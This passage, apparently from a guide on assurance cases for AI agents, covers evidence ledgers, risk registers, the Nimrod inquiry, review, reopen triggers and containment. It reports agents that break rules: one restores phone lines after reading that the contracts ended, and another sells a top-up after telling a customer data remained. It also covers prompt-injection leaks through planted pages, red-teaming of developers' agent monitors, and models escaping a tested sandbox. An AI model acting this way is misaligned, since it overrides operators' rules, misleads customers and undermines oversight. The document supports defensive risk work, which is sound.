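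One rule prohibits the agent from restoring a phone line after reading that the line's contract has ended. The agent read this in 32 runs and restored the line anyway in 30, 22 of which the benchmark counted as successes. When Huang replayed the requests through a gate that enforces the rule, the gate blocked all 30. The ledger therefore lists the rule as established for an agent with the gate and violated for the agent without it. Evidence about one version of an agent doesn't automatically apply to another, even if they differ in only one component.

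An agent can also satisfy a claim's wording while defeating its purpose. Another rule requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling extra data. The agent never broke this rule, but in one run it checked twice, told the customer that plenty of data was left, and then sold a $2 top-up anyway. Huang doesn't treat the 49 unflagged runs as compliant either, because a failure that none of the methods tests for would go undetected. Huang used simplified versions of most of the methods, so the trial shows that the bookkeeping works but doesn't show how accurate the methods are.

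### The register as an index

With a case in place, the risk register doesn't need to carry the argument itself. It can list the claims, point to the evidence for each, and keep track of open doubts. Safety engineers use hazard logs in a similar way. The row for a leak through a finished report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A planted page gets a client's plans out through a finished report |
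| Residual score | Impact 5, likelihood 2 |
| Basis for the likelihood | 750 adaptive attacks on version 12, and an estimate of ten planted pages a year |
| Open doubts | A better attacker; more planted pages than expected |
| Who settles them | The security team, by 1 March |
| Accepted by | The director who answers to clients |
| Reopen when | The model, tools or permissions change, or the logs show an eleventh planted page |

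A reader who disagrees with the 2 can see which estimate to dispute. Most rows don't need this much work. The row for a runaway search bill, for example, needs only a spending limit and a note that somebody has tested it.

### The Nimrod safety case

The most serious objection to assurance cases is that people write them to confirm decisions they have already made. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

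According to Haddon-Cave, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. An operator whose agent has run for six months without a known leak could easily make the same assumption from far less experience.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sees this as a problem with the method, not just with one bad example. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that people can always find an argument that something is safe and tend to look for evidence that confirms it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the result as a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time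 making it safe.

Leveson (2011) also wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed the paper, called this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any form of regulation, and regulators may well demand safety cases where the danger is greatest.

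The criticism about confirmation bias is harder to answer. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think that some of Leveson's criticisms rest on false premises, but they find others credible. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve, even though they support the method (Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). An operator therefore shouldn't assume that writing a case makes its agent safer. The case helps only if it leads someone to change the agent, test it further or decide against using it.

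### Reviewers, recorded doubts and the power to refuse

Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod case had that too. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the case, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. A reviewer who sees only the finished document depends on what its writers chose to include. In October 2026, Rein and Kaufman reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's own monitoring of its agents. A reviewer of the research agent needs similar access, including to the live settings and the agent's memory, and permission to attack the agent. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* similarly suggests that inspectors may learn more from a day on site than from a document.

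Recording doubts counters confirmation bias more directly, because it gives somebody the job of finding reasons why the claim might be false. *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about characterising and managing such doubts, and other researchers have used language models to suggest them. This use of a model is fairly safe because a person can discard poor suggestions. Outsiders can also check the list of doubts. An operator that lists no unresolved doubts when it launches an agent that reads the open web probably hasn't searched for them thoroughly.

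The reviewer also needs the power to refuse. Under UK Government guidance for military projects, an independent safety assessor reviews whether the results are reasonable, and a separate safety regulator reviews the case against the regulations. A small operator can't copy this structure, but before testing starts it can write down which results would stop the launch. For the research agent, one leak in 750 attempts could be enough. If nobody at the operator can name such a result, the decision has already been made and the case can't change it.

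Keeping the case short also helps. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described safety cases as an aid to thinking and returned to an earlier proposal to call them "Risk Cases" and follow six principles, including that they be succinct and home-grown. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the concern about length persists. In June 2026 the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) replaced two of its guides for inspectors with one, to remove what ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) calls unnecessary complexity, duplication and detail. The new guide, ONR's *Safety cases*, has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod case. Under ONR's rules, the organisation responsible for a site writes and owns its safety case. An operator that buys a finished case from a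 consultant may satisfy a client, but its staff will have learned little about the agent.

### What should reopen the case

The case for the research agent applies to version 12, so any change to the agent could invalidate some of the evidence. Rebuilding the case after every change would be too slow and is usually unnecessary.

| Change | Evidence that goes out of date | Evidence that probably still holds |
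|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Both results from the 750 attacks | The proof, and the shutdown rehearsal |
| A new tool | The tests, and the proof's assumption that all web traffic goes through the monitor | The shutdown rehearsal, if the same switch also stops the new tool |
| A wider permission, such as access to every client's folder | The estimate of the harm, and the director's acceptance | The rate at which planted text slants reports |
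| A newly published attack | The tests, if the testers didn't try anything like it | The proof, unless the attack breaks one of its assumptions |

A yearly review can't keep up with this. If the developer replaced the research agent's model every ten weeks, about the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the operator's case, written for one version and reviewed once a year, would describe the running agent for only about 19% of the year. New attacks can be published at any time. A yearly review is still useful for slow changes, such as staff forgetting how to shut the agent down.

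The operator can reduce the work by fixing the model version, if the developer allows it, and testing the next version before switching. Hazards Forum notes that even a continuously updated system needs a fixed configuration at the point of assessment. If the developer updates the model without notice, the operator could run the same 100 attacks every night and reopen the case when the success rate jumps. A fixed list of attacks can't show that the agent is safe, but it is an easy way to notice that the model has changed.

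Someone must also be responsible for noticing the other triggers. An engineer who adds a tool knows about it at once, so the operator can set the software not to start if it includes a tool that isn't listed in the case. A member of the security team needs about an hour a week to read about published attacks. Until the affected part of the case is up to date, the operator can withdraw the agent's access to client folders and let it continue with ordinary reports.

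### Developers' risk reports

Developers of leading models publish documents that resemble parts of an assurance case. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that newer ones have replaced, makes claims about risk and describes internal agent monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) had a staff member with substantial access attack some of those systems for three weeks. The exercise found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the report's major claims. This is better evidence than the report alone because someone outside the company tried to prove it wrong, though the test was limited in effort and scope.

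METR, rather than a developer, wrote the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI pursue aims that their developers don't intend. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. An outside author has less reason than a developer to reach a convenient conclusion, although METR still depended on the companies' cooperation.

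Both documents concern the developers' own use of their models, with different tools and data, and neither covers a planted page that reaches the research agent. The operator could cite them only as background on a supplier.

Operators could still copy how METR handles redactions. Any public version of a security case has to leave out details that would help attackers, so readers can't tell whether it also leaves out bad news. METR states that none of the information the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. The research agent's reviewer could sign a similar statement for clients, to give them some assurance about the parts they can't read.

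### Building for containment and reversal

Some people would spend less effort on evaluating agents and more on limiting what agents can do. Evaluation is immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable AI systems, and finds that practices often don't fit established risk management. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that studies of injection defences use different agents, attacks and success criteria, and concludes that together they show the defences partly reduce risk but are not a general solution. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about agents built for a single application, which they think developers can secure through careful design.

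The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be less risky than automating it.

Containment makes the claim easier to support. The operator mostly needs facts about permissions and networks to argue that an agent under an attacker's control can't reach anything valuable, whereas arguing that the agent resists planted text requires predicting what attackers will think of. But containment needs evidence too, and testing may not be enough. OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 from a sandbox that the company had tested. Reversing the damage works for slanted reports but not for leaks.

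Taken literally, the agencies' advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks would keep the research agent out of client folders. The operator could then drop the 5% claim, the proof and most of the 750 attacks, and its case would only have to cover the risk of slanted reports, which employees can correct. If the operator still wants the agent to read client plans, its case also needs the claim that the tailored reports are worth the added risk. It could test this before it pays for any of the security work by having employees compare reports written with and without the plans.
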